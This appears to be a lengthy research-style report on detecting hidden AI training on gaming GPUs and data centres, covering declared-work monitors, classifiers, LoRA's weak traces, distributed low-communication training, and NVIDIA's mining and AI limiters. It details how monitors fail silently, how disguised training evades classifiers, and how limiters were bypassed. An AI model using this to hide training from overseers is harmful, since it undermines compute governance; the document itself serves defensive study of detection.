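On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting between 5.1 seconds and four minutes, inside text generation. Four were cut off by the end of a recording. The monitor detected the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. That is close to the minimum, because the monitor needs three windows a second apart, which take at least two seconds to collect. An alarm was already on when 47 of the 188 episodes began. Kimpson counted these as detected because the monitor rarely flagged the text generation between episodes.

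The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the card was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The remaining half hour was text generation and produced no alarms, though a test that short is statistically compatible with as many as 6.3 false alarms an hour. The test day included no prompt reading, which is the declared work that most resembles training.

### Loud and silent failures

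The method depends entirely on the inspector's recordings, which Kimpson calls the reference. If a type of declared work is missing from both sets of recordings, the monitor raises constant alarms over permitted work, as it did when Kimpson left out idle time, so the inspector knows that something is wrong.

A silent failure is more dangerous. Kimpson fitted the model only to text generation but set the threshold with recordings of both text generation and idling. Because the model was not fitted to idling, it gave idling very high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training scored below the new threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarm on declared work, so from the outside it looked like a working monitor.

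Training in the reference data causes the same problem. If it gets into the first set, the model learns to treat it as declared work. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of the second set exceeds, so once training makes up about 5 percent of that set, the threshold falls among the scores for training. At that point, the hidden run that most resembled declared work went completely undetected.

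An inspector can test a monitor that raises no alarms by running a known training job. In such a test, the monitor that had missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17 percent of the windows, while the working one flagged 100 percent, which exposed the fault. An ordinary training job would not have exposed the problem when the second set contained training, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training but missed the best-hidden run. Kimpson recommends test jobs that resemble declared work as closely as hidden training might.

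Reference recordings go out of date even when they are made honestly. A reference made from about four minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29 percent of text generation on other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of that day's run. Kimpson's main reference, which covered several days, had a false-positive rate on the test day of 0.6 percent for text generation and 0.1 percent for idling.

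### Why a home PC lacks what this method needs

The owner of a gaming PC would have to declare every game, browser, video editor and chatbot, and update the list before trying anything new. An inspector would then have to supervise recordings of each program on several days, and probably while it was doing different things. Kimpson's experiment treated reading prompts and generating text as two types of work, even with the same model. A game has menus, cutscenes, quiet rooms and battles, and a new driver or a different screen resolution could change the recordings of all of them.

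Without a list of declared work, Kimpson's monitor would raise an alarm during most ordinary use. During 57 minutes of undeclared non-AI work, it was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Its scores can't show which alarms involve training, because hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

Adding more declared work would make the monitor raise fewer alarms but might also make it less sensitive. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, so the ranges already overlapped slightly with only three types of work from one small model. Kimpson did not test the method with a longer list. If the monitor had to accept hundreds of games, some might well resemble training closely enough to hide the training.

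Some personal computers have something like a declaration, such as a school laptop that allows five approved programs or a workstation that only renders film. These are much closer to Kimpson's setting than a gaming PC is. The inspector would still need recordings from that type of machine, and laptops have no separate power cable for the graphics chip to attach the probe to. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another workshop paper, applies a model fitted to one class of work to the GPU's own power readings. Using these readings would avoid the cable problem, but the owner could tamper with them.

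### Both approaches on the same recordings

Kimpson also built supervised classifiers after Gargiulo and Kulp's design and compared them with the check of declared work. The table shows how each detector did on the best-hidden training run and how often it wrongly flagged text generation:

| Detector | What it learned from | Hidden run detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier built from separate recordings | Training, inference, non-AI work | 0.6% | 0.0% |
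| Classifier without disguised examples | Declared work, training, non-AI work | 100% | 5.3% |
| Classifier with disguised examples | Declared work, ordinary and disguised training, non-AI work | 100% | 1.5% |
| Check of declared work | Declared work only | 100% | 0.6% |

The classifier built from separate recordings had an F1 score of 0.933 on its own type of data, but it missed almost all of the hidden training and flagged every recording of prompt reading. Only the programs and recording sessions had changed, not the card or the probe, so Kimpson warns against using this result to rank the two approaches. The result still raises doubts about how well a classifier from one laboratory would work on the varied software of a home PC.

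The classifier with disguised examples had learned from recordings of the same card and declared work, which are the most favourable conditions for supervised classification. It detected all 188 episodes, as the check of declared work did, but raised three false alarms in half an hour of text generation. Its threshold was also fragile, because nearly all declared windows in the second set had scored exactly zero and the threshold was therefore zero. Once the first stage had labelled a window as AI work, it took only one of the second stage's 500 trees voting for training to flag it.

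The supervised classifier was clearly better in one respect, because it raised no alarms on the undeclared non-AI work that kept the other monitor in alarm. A monitor for home PCs needs to behave this way, but the classifier was trained on similar non-AI programs and might do worse with unfamiliar ones.

Kimpson repeated Gargiulo and Kulp's test on their recordings, but with a lower sampling rate and 25 features instead of 30, and got 90.8 percent accuracy rather than 97. The lower rate alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since Gargiulo and Kulp got 94.9 and 96.1 percent at the two nearest rates they tried. The difference suggests that details of the setup can shift accuracy by several percentage points even when the recordings are the same.

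### Games and other untested cases

The most serious gap for home use is that none of the three studies included games in its workloads, so the false-positive rate for games is unknown. Games are the most common demanding use of a gaming card.

Rahman and Tajdari's rendering runs are a poor substitute for games. Over 30 seconds, a game might be easier to distinguish from training than a renderer is, because the game waits between frames and its scenes change. But a game with a frame-rate limit and a steady view might produce very even readings, as some training does.

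A useful test would record dozens of games on several consumer graphics cards and hold out whole games from the classifier's training data, not just single runs. It would also need to include games that use AI upscaling or train a small network while rendering. It should report false alarms per hour of play, because a low false-alarm rate per time window can still mean several alarms in an evening.

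Such a test should also include several programs running at once. Someone might play a game while streaming it, or chat with a local model while a video exports. The ordinary recordings in these studies generally show one job at a time. NVML's power and utilization readings combine all the programs on a card, so fine-tuning in the background of a game could look different from either activity alone.

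All of these experiments used NVIDIA hardware, and Rahman and Tajdari tested only models released since 2020. None included AMD or Intel graphics cards, Apple computers or phones. Training and inference should also differ physically on those chips, but the readings are different. On an Apple laptop, for instance, the processor and graphics unit share memory, so high memory use could come from a browser. A classifier that had learned only from well-cooled desktop cards might also fail to recognize training on an overheating phone.

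The tests on consumer hardware also cover very few machines. Two PCs with the same graphics card can differ in cooling, power limits and drivers, and many owners change their card's clock speeds.

Rahman plans to test outside sensors on six RTX 3090 gaming cards. In *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, his project page on the research-funding site Manifund, he explains that someone could exploit weaknesses in NVIDIA's software and in operating systems to falsify NVML readings. The budget includes a thermal camera, microphones, temperature and magnetic sensors, and a Rogowski coil like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used. Although the cards are consumer models, they will sit in open frames, where a sensor is much easier to attach than inside a closed PC case.

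## Why small fine-tuning runs are harder to detect than frontier-scale training

A sensor has less to detect on a gaming card than in a data centre, even when the sensor is easy to attach. Frontier-scale training, which produces the largest current models, takes months on thousands of linked data-centre chips and needs its own buildings and power supply. LoRA fine-tuning at home can finish within an hour on one card. LoRA also weakens some of the traces a detector could use to recognize training of any size.

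### The size of the job

Suppose that someone uses LoRA to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of 80 novels. LoRA takes about 4ND FLOP, compared with 6ND for full training, so the run needs

4 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP.

The table compares this with a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size above which the former US executive order required a report. Both columns use 10^14 FLOP per second for each card and 500 watts for the card and the equipment around it.

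| | LoRA at home | Frontier-scale training |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Cards | 1 | 116,000 |
| Duration | 53 minutes | 100 days |
| Power | 500 watts | 58 megawatts |
| Energy | 0.44 kWh | 139 million kWh |

The larger run takes about 310 million times as much arithmetic as the LoRA run. Data-centre chips do more work per watt than the table assumes, but the larger run would probably still draw tens of megawatts. The LoRA run uses about as much electricity as an hour of playing a demanding game.

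Only the fastest gaming cards could plausibly reach 10^14 FLOP a second. Avinash's RTX 4060 ran at about 4.4 × 10^12, less than a twentieth of that. At this lower speed, and with the recomputation that a card with little memory needs, the same job would take about 30 hours. The card would use around 3 kWh at the 95 watts Avinash assumed.

Time and energy are also poor guides to how much training a machine has done. Avinash trained the same model on the same 573,206 tokens in two 16-bit number formats, which took 16 minutes with one and 28 with the other. *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2026) reports more than 6.9 kWh on one data-centre card, the A40, for models with at most 360 million parameters, while an A100 stayed below 1.5 kWh with the same settings. This comparison is rough because the machines differed in more than their cards. On each type of card, model size explained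 less than 10 percent of the variation in energy, while the number of training steps between exchanges explained 85 to 91 percent. Someone with only an electricity bill therefore could not infer the size of the model.

### What LoRA removes from the traces

LoRA does not compute gradients for the frozen weights, so it takes about twice the arithmetic of inference, compared with three times for full training. The adapters add very little arithmetic. A rank-8 adapter adds 0.4 percent to the forward pass of a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, according to the count in *DATE-LM* (2025), a paper on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data.

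LoRA weakens Rahman and Tajdari's argument that nobody can train a model without using extra energy, because it needs only half as much extra as full training. If one in ten tokens a machine processed were for training and the rest for inference, full training would make it do 20 percent more arithmetic than inference alone, and LoRA 10 percent more.

However, LoRA can take longer than full fine-tuning even though it needs less arithmetic. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed both methods on an A100 with batches of four 512-token texts, but did not measure power. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the forward and backward passes together took 222 milliseconds with LoRA and 177 with full fine-tuning. Ko attributes this to the adapters, which the card has to process one after another as separate small operations. The LoRA passes took 3.6 times as long as a forward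 pass without adapters, so LoRA differed from inference more in time than in arithmetic.

Ko expects LoRA to save time only with much larger models, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that LoRA was generally much faster than full fine-tuning on models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The energy argument may therefore be stronger for the smallest models than for the 8-billion-parameter model in the example.

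LoRA has a larger effect on the optimizer update. For the 8-billion-parameter model, an adapter with 40 million parameters cuts the data that each update moves through memory from 224 GB to 1.1 GB, so the dip in power that a detector would look for is shorter.

The person who trains the adapter chooses its size. According to Thinking Machines, adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, range from 3 million parameters at rank 1 to 700 million at rank 256. Even a rank 1 adapter matched full fine-tuning when the researchers trained the model on maths problems with rewards for correct answers. When they trained it on example texts, LoRA matched full fine-tuning as long as the dataset wasn't too large for the adapter.

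A hobbyist therefore loses little by choosing LoRA, which happens to leave weaker traces. A frontier developer can't use LoRA for the main training run because it underperforms on the very large datasets the run needs.

On a phone, LoRA can split the traces of training between two processors. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes a system that multiplies by the frozen weights on the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit built mainly for running finished models. These multiplications make up most of the arithmetic, but they don't update any parameters. The rest of the training runs on the ordinary processor. The paper isn't about detection, but a detector that monitored only the NPU would miss the optimizer updates.

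### Detection rates with one card and with several

A single card exchanges no gradients with other chips, so a detector on a typical home PC can't use this trace at all. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that the traffic helps. The table breaks down their test on disguises that the classifier had not learned from:

| Disguised training | Could the evader study the classifier? | Detection rate |
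|---|---|---|
| Several cards, four families | No | 99.6–100% |
| One card, 14 families | No | 93.8% on average |
| One card, full fine-tuning | Yes | 87.4% |
| One card, LoRA | Yes | 42.6% |

Only the LoRA evader could study the classifier, so the gap between 99.6 and 42.6 percent can't all be attributed to the number of cards. Full fine-tuning with the same access is a fairer comparison. Both disguises mixed training with inference, and the classifier detected full fine-tuning about twice as often as LoRA. The LoRA figure comes from only three versions of the disguise, so it could easily change with more tests.

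Among evaders without access to the classifier, training on several cards was detected about six percentage points more often than training on one. Part of this gap may come from how the test worked. The four families that used several cards were similar, so when Rahman and Tajdari left one out, the classifier could still learn from the other three. The gap appeared only once the classifier had such examples. An earlier version that had not learned from any of the four detected 71 to 100 percent of their training, depending on the disguise, and 83 to 100 percent of training under the new single-card disguises from the same round.

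Rahman and Tajdari attribute the advantage to the number of signals an evader has to disguise. That is plausible, but they tested at most eight cards in one machine. Frontier-scale training connects thousands of cards in many machines through a different kind of network. Rahman and Tajdari expect communication at that scale to remain distinctive, but leave testing this to future work.

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected hidden LoRA training 48 to 88 percent of the time, a statistical interval that reflects how much the result varied between their 17 models. The rate is low because the classifier calculates its features over a whole five-second recording, and a brief update barely changes those features.

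The added rule, which raised the rate to at least 98 percent, looks for the lowest point in the recording. Software measures the strength of the current in slices of half a millisecond, averages it over 20 milliseconds at a time and calculates

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average / median strength).

If the median strength is 10 and the lowest average is 3.2, the depth is 0.68, which was typical of the hidden LoRA runs. Forward and backward passes alone give a depth near zero. The rule changes a label from inference to training if the depth exceeds a threshold and the dip passes the frequency check that excludes idle moments.

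The test favoured the rule. The pair designed the rule for this particular disguise and didn't test it on any others. They also applied it only to the hidden LoRA recordings when they calculated the higher detection rate.

Its false alarms are a bigger concern for home use. When the pair tested the rule on recordings they had not used to set its threshold, the false-alarm rate for the classifier that reached 98 percent rose by 2.5 percentage points. For a monitor that checked a PC every five seconds, or 720 times an hour, that increase would add 18 false alarms an hour.

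Games could give worse results than that because they pause for menus and loading screens. The frequency check might identify these pauses, but nobody has tested it on a gaming card.

### The cost of hiding

Disguised training is slower because the card spends part of its time waiting or doing other work. The slowest of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises makes a run take 3.3 times as long as full fine-tuning. At that rate, the LoRA run in the example would take just under three hours instead of 53 minutes and use about one extra kilowatt-hour.

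The true slowdown for LoRA is probably greater, since the pair compared it with full fine-tuning rather than with ordinary LoRA, which was faster. But even if it were tenfold, the run would finish overnight, in nine hours.

At frontier scale, the same factor of 3.3 would turn 100 days into almost 11 months. A developer who wanted to keep to 100 days would need about 380,000 of the cards in the table instead of 116,000. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives a formula that shows why the delay matters so much. The longest training run worth starting lasts

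T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending on AI. A developer who takes longer than T will fall behind a competitor who starts later with better chips, better software and more money. Rahman uses current growth factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year. Their natural logarithms add up to 2.67, which gives a limit of about four and a half months. An 11-month run would last more than twice as long.

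Rahman and Tajdari likewise conclude that such disguises make no economic sense at frontier scale, though they give no calculation. The conclusion depends on AI progress staying fast. Rahman assumes annual growth of 6, 50 and 3 percent if a strict treaty slows progress, which raises the limit to about two years. A slow, hidden run would then be much easier to justify. The formula hardly matters for hobbyists, because they aren't competing with anyone.

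Hiding AI work can also leave new traces. On Rahman and Tajdari's RTX 5080 desktop, four of the disguises made the main processor work hard. The computer, excluding its graphics card, then drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI work and scientific computing. NVML doesn't report this power, but their smart plug measured it. The extra power could justify an inspection in a data centre, but it would mean little on a gaming PC, because games also use the main processor heavily.

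### Evidence outside the computer

An inspector can find a frontier-scale data centre without access to its chips. Rahman considers such sites impossible to hide, because satellite images show the buildings and the electricity grid has to supply them. Tens of thousands of homes could run on 58 megawatts, and a utility has to plan for a load that size before the site opens.

Chip orders can also reveal frontier-scale training. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, so 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 29,000 of them. At Rahman's assumed price of $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost over $700 million. A purchase of this size leaves records with the manufacturer and the banks, and many employees will know about it.

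None of this evidence exists for the LoRA run. Its owner may have bought the card years earlier to play games, and the electricity company can't distinguish an hour of fine-tuning from an hour of gaming. Detection therefore depends entirely on the measurements, which are least reliable on this kind of machine.

Outside evidence also makes a classifier's mistakes easier to catch at large sites. If it wrongly flags a known data centre, an inspector can compare the result with the site's contracts and interview its staff, but nobody can do this for each of 30,000 homes flagged in one evening.

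Rahman and Tajdari call detection on a single card much less important than detection on several. This is reasonable for enforcing rules on frontier-scale training, which one card can't perform. But for rules about what people fine-tune at home, the main case to detect is training on a single card.

### Frontier-scale training on many small machines

Ordinary training methods make it impractical for a developer to avoid using a large building by spreading one frontier-scale run over many small sites. In a data-parallel run for a 70-billion-parameter model, each machine has to exchange up to 280 GB of gradients at every step. Sending that much over a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take more than six hours.

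Low-communication training makes the exchanges both rarer and smaller. In DiLoCo, a widely used family of such methods, each round works as follows:

- Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
- It trains its copy on its own data for H steps, without contacting the other sites.
- It calculates how much each parameter has changed and compresses the result.
- The sites exchange and average these changes, apply them to the model and start the next round.

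The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters over the internet. The machines compressed the changes they exchanged by a factor of 146. If each change would otherwise take 16 bits, this shrinks an exchange from 145 GB to about 1 GB, which a connection of 100 megabits a second can send in 80 seconds. The machines spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. The run took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 0.5 percent of 10^26 FLOP.

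Rahman's paper estimates how far a determined developer could take this. The model assumes 100-megabit connections, up to two years of training, and sites with no more computing power than 16 H100s, the limit above which one proposed treaty would require registration. It then makes two deductions:

C_quality = C × η × χ.

C is the number of operations the chips perform. The factor η covers losses from spreading the run across sites. Most of these losses arise because each site's copy of the model diverges from the others, and the average of several good copies can be worse than any of them. The factor χ covers the loss from training a model that is too small for the amount of data, which happens because the model has to fit into one site's memory.

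With 34 sites, for example, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying by η = 0.37 leaves 10^25, and multiplying by χ = 0.625 leaves 6.4 × 10^24. The resulting model is as good as one trained in a single data centre with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Compute after η | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute after η and χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
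| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

With two sites, χ is 0.98, so rounding hides its effect. The lower rows are much less certain than the upper ones. Rahman fitted the losses to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. The estimates also assume that the developer has enough good training data, which at the largest sizes would mean more text than anyone has collected from the open web.

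Each of these 34 "small" sites costs about $900,000, and all the hardware that Rahman considers is made for data centres, not gaming PCs. A gaming card with 32 GB can fully train a model of about 2 billion parameters at most. Using 10^26 FLOP on a model of that size would take more than 8,000 trillion tokens, hundreds of times as many as the largest runs in Rahman's model. A larger model would have to be split between homes, which would need to exchange intermediate results for every batch. Rahman allows for such splitting between data-centre sites, at a further loss of efficiency, but nobody seems to have modelled it for gaming cards. A frontier-scale run hidden in ordinary homes therefore looks unlikely for now.

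Spreading a training run across many sites does little to hide it from a trusted monitor on the chips. Each site still updates the full model and may still exchange gradients among its own chips, which would leave strong traces. It is harder to find the sites and prove that they are part of the same run. Rahman thinks internet monitoring would fail because the traffic is encrypted and needs less than 40 megabits a second, which an ordinary US household connection can carry. Tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting suspected sites look more promising. Thousands of sites need many more purchases and employees than one data centre, so a developer who spreads out a run to avoid satellites becomes easier to expose through purchase records and employees.

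Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic, but they consider runs on rented chips. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can support frontier-scale training, and that these companies verify their customers' identities and report large jobs. Their method first compares each job's total compute, speed and internal data traffic with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as possible training.

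The method then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, combining jobs that run one after another and simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. Suppose a customer splits a run of 10^26 FLOP into 25 jobs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each and rents chips from five companies. Each job is below the limit of 10^26 FLOP, but Seferis and Fist suggest counting jobs of 10^24 FLOP or more, so the total would reach the limit and lead to an inspection.

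Seferis and Fist's main argument is that a customer can disguise training by running pointless calculations alongside it, but can't remove the arithmetic that training requires. This is convincing for total compute but less so for data traffic, which low-communication training reduces. They acknowledge that their method would fail if the jobs hardly needed to communicate. They considered this unlikely, partly because the experiments they knew of had used models with at most a billion parameters, but Covenant-72B is more than 70 times that size.

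A cloud company might still notice the remaining traffic. An exchange for a 160-billion-parameter model, as in the 34-site example, would take about 2 GB even after 150-fold compression, and Seferis and Fist argue that ordinary training shouldn't exchange data with the outside at all. Rahman's sites are privately owned, so no cloud company can record the transfers or link them to a customer. This explains much of the difference between the two papers. Neither paper tested its detection methods on records of real jobs.

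Seferis and Fist accept a high rate of false alarms because few companies run jobs of this size. Their method could not be applied to millions of home PCs, whose owners don't report their jobs to anyone. They also say the method fails for fine-tuning, even in principle. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, someone else can remove its safety training at very little cost, and the model's capabilities can't be inferred from the compute used for that step. The LoRA run in the example is about three million times smaller than the smallest job their method would count.

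## Graphics cards built to limit mining or AI work

A manufacturer can also hinder training without reporting it to anyone, by selling graphics cards that do such work slowly. NVIDIA has sold gaming cards that limit cryptocurrency mining, and others with reduced AI performance. A manufacturer can design such a card in two ways. A workload limiter detects a particular kind of program while it runs and slows it down. A built-in limit removes or weakens parts of the card that the program needs, so the card doesn't have to identify the program to slow it down. A workload limiter can misidentify programs, as any classifier can. A built-in limit avoids this problem, but it slows every program that needs the same parts.

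### A limiter for Ethereum mining

Until September 2022, owners of gaming cards could earn money by mining Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency. A mining program ran one number after another through a fixed calculation, called a hash, until a result fell below a target. The first miner to find such a number could add the next block of transactions to Ethereum's public record and received a reward. A miner's expected income rose with the hash rate, the number of attempts per second. In early 2021, miners bought so many graphics cards that gamers had trouble finding any.

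NVIDIA responded with the Lite Hash Rate limiter, introduced with the RTX 3060 in February 2021. The company disclosed only that the driver detected "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. It also claimed that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), NVIDIA later added the limiter to other gaming cards, but only to newly made ones.

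| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | NVIDIA launches the RTX 3060 with the limiter |
| March 2021 | NVIDIA releases a driver without the limit by mistake, then withdraws it |
| From May 2021 | NVIDIA adds the limiter to newly made cards of other models |
| August 2021 | A mining program reaches about 70 percent of the full hash rate |
| May 2022 | Another program reaches the full rate on an RTX 3080 Ti |
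| 15 September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining |
| October 2022 | NVIDIA removes the limit in driver 522.25 |

The limit first failed because NVIDIA itself released a driver that removed it. The handshake presumably checked that a driver came from NVIDIA, so it accepted this one. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people could keep the copies they had already downloaded. In early 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ threatened to publish a way around the limit if NVIDIA didn't meet its demands, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. The group seems not to have carried out the threat. Still, a manufacturer that can switch off its own limiter can lose control of the means to do so, through theft or accident.

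PC Gamer's verdict of "mostly meaningless" is a little harsh. On the RTX 3080 Ti, which went on sale in June 2021, the limit worked fully for about two months, reduced miners' hash rate by around 30 percent for another nine, and had no effect for the last four months of Ethereum mining. Some owners of other models also reported no improvement from the full bypass.

When PC Gamer tested the driver that removed the limit, an RTX 3080 Ti went from 75 to 103 million hashes a second. The old rate was 73 percent of the new one rather than half, probably because the mining program in the test had already got around part of the limit.

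Even 15 months of protection would be short for a limit on training. Miners lost interest in these cards when Ethereum stopped using mining, but people can use a gaming card for fine-tuning for as long as it works. A bypass that appeared in the card's second year would let owners remove the limit from every card already sold.

### Why mining was an easier target than training

Ethereum's rules specified every step of the hash. For each attempt, the program had to read 64 pieces of data, each 128 bytes long, from a table that had grown to about 5 GB by 2022. It couldn't know the position of the next piece until it had processed the last one. That makes 8,192 bytes per attempt, so at the full rate in PC Gamer's test the card had to read

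103 million × 8,192 bytes = 844 GB per second.

PC Gamer mined Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum with a nearly identical algorithm, on an RTX 3080 Ti. Mining kept the card's memory, which can deliver at most 912 GB a second, almost fully busy with scattered reads for hours while the card did very little arithmetic. Few other programs do that. NVIDIA may have used different attributes to detect mining, but the algorithm had many to choose from.

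Miners couldn't change this pattern much, because every other computer in the network could check a result and would reject one that didn't follow from the prescribed reads. A person training a model faces no such check, and can change the batch size, number format, optimizer or timing of the steps and still get a useful model.

All training involves gradients and parameter updates, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier shows that their side effects are detectable on NVIDIA cards. But its false-positive rate of 3.06 percent would be awkward for a company whose customers bought the card for games. NVIDIA only wanted to make its cards less attractive to miners, so missing some mining mattered much less than slowing down games by mistake.

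The mining limiter avoided that risk by detecting only a very specific workload. As a result, several other cryptocurrencies could still be mined at full speed, according to PC Gamer. A training limiter would face a harder version of the same tradeoff. If it detected only one popular LoRA program, people could switch to another, but if it responded to heavy matrix multiplication in general, it would also slow chatbots and image generators.

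Slowing a program down also deters mining much more than it deters fine-tuning. In a made-up example, a card earns $3 a day from mining and uses $1 worth of electricity. At half the hash rate and the same power draw, income falls to $1.50 and profit falls by three quarters, from $2 to 50 cents. At half speed, Avinash's fine-tuning run would take just under two hours instead of 58 minutes, and someone who wants the finished model would probably wait.

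### The RTX 5090 D and the three-second lock

In January 2025, NVIDIA announced the RTX 5090 D for China, where US export rules restrict what it can sell. The card had the same number of cores and the same clock speeds as the RTX 5090, NVIDIA's fastest gaming card. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*, only its AI performance was lower, at 2,375 AI TOPS instead of 3,352, or 29 percent lower. AI TOPS are trillions of low-precision operations per second, mostly on the card's matrix units. NVIDIA had not explained how it reduced the AI performance.

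Before the RTX 5090D went on sale, a user of the Chinese hardware forum Chiphell claimed that the card locks itself after three seconds when it detects AI inference or mining, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*. The user also claimed that owners couldn't raise its power limit or use it together with other graphics cards.

The claim that the RTX 5090 D has a workload limiter for AI comes from a single forum user. Generative AI was supposedly exempt, which is puzzling because chatbots and image generators are generative AI and run by inference. The official figures aren't evidence of a limiter either, because matrix units that always ran 29 percent slower would give the same result.

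An owner could distinguish the two explanations by repeating a large matrix multiplication for ten seconds and recording the speed throughout. A card with a built-in limit would be slow from the start, while a card with a lock would slow down after about three seconds. Cooling and power management can also slow a card after a few seconds, so the owner would have to run the same test on an ordinary RTX 5090 under the same conditions.

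A limiter based on duration would make some technical sense, because even games that train a radiance cache do so only in brief bursts. A three-second limit on uninterrupted matrix work might leave most games unaffected. It would still slow someone who generated pictures overnight, and it couldn't distinguish training from inference.

### The US export thresholds

The United States introduced its controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024, as CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* recounts. The controls require a licence for exports of chips above certain performance thresholds. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is calculated as

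TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

The threshold for gaming cards is 4,800. NVIDIA's AI TOPS figures for these cards refer to 4-bit numbers and assume that half the values in a matrix are zeros, which the chip can skip. The export rules don't count this shortcut, so the published figure has to be halved first:

- RTX 5090: 3,352 / 2 × 4 = 6,704
- RTX 5090 D: 2,375 / 2 × 4 = 4,750

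The second result matches the score that Tom's Hardware reported. NVIDIA evidently chose the cut to bring the card just below the threshold. Nothing suggests that training, or any other AI work, becomes impractical at 4,750.

The original 2022 rules covered only chips that had both high computing power and very fast links to other chips, so they did not cover gaming cards. Bill Drexel of the think tank CNAS wrote in *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse* that a rule based on computing power alone would be simpler, but could catch gaming cards and hurt both American chipmakers and their Chinese customers. In October 2023, the government dropped the condition on links, which put the RTX 4090 about 10 percent over the limit. NVIDIA replaced it in China with the RTX 4090 D, which had 14,592 cores instead of 16,384.

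Whether a card needs a licence also depends on how its maker sells it. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the 2023 rules added a threshold for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The RTX 5090 D's chip measures about 750 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.3. That would exceed the strictest threshold for data-centre chips, 5.92, but a gaming card only has to stay below 4,800 TPP.

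In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) propose replacing this marketing-based distinction with one based on the chip's architecture. They searched for chip designs that comply with the rules and run language models as fast as possible. Their best designs processed prompts 4 percent faster and generated replies 27 percent faster than a restricted chip they used as a baseline. Chips can therefore still get faster under a limit on TPP, especially at generating replies, which depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

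Ning and Wentzlaff found that combining performance metrics with limits on the architecture predicted a chip's real speed much better than theoretical computing power alone. The spread in performance among chips that met the same criteria was up to 42.4 times narrower. They also describe how a policy could specify gaming chips that are inherently limited in AI performance. Their experiments covered inference, so they don't show how much such a chip would slow training.

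A fixed threshold also covers more cards as technology improves. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit computing performance doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. The RTX 5080, a much cheaper card than the RTX 5090, already reaches about three quarters of the TPP threshold. If gaming cards improved as fast as data-centre chips, its successor would need a licence too. Ordinary cards would take longer to reach a memory threshold.

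The same researchers calculate that recent changes to the US rules reduce the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled data-centre chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. If Chinese companies can buy much faster data-centre chips, slowing down a gaming card achieves less.

Export thresholds also do not restrict how a buyer uses a card. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls depend on someone verifying the end use, detecting resale through other countries and stopping buyers from combining several weaker chips, but provide no means of doing any of this. Two RTX 5090 Ds have a combined TPP of 9,500, well above that of one unrestricted RTX 5090. How efficiently they could train a model together depends on the connection between them.

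### Less memory, slower sums and no direct links

In August 2025, NVIDIA released a second version of its card for the Chinese market, the RTX 5090 D v2, presumably because the US government had by then extended its licence requirements to chips with high memory bandwidth. The v2 has 24 GB of memory instead of 32, and three quarters as many data lines between the memory and the chip. These limits are built into the hardware, so software can't restore the missing memory.

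| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090 D | RTX 5090 D v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI TOPS | 3,352 | 2,375 | 2,375 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 32 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.79 TB/s | 1.79 TB/s | 1.34 TB/s |
| Replies from an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, at most | 112 tokens/s | 112 tokens/s | 84 tokens/s |
| Full training at 16 bytes per parameter, before activations | 2 billion parameters | 2 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
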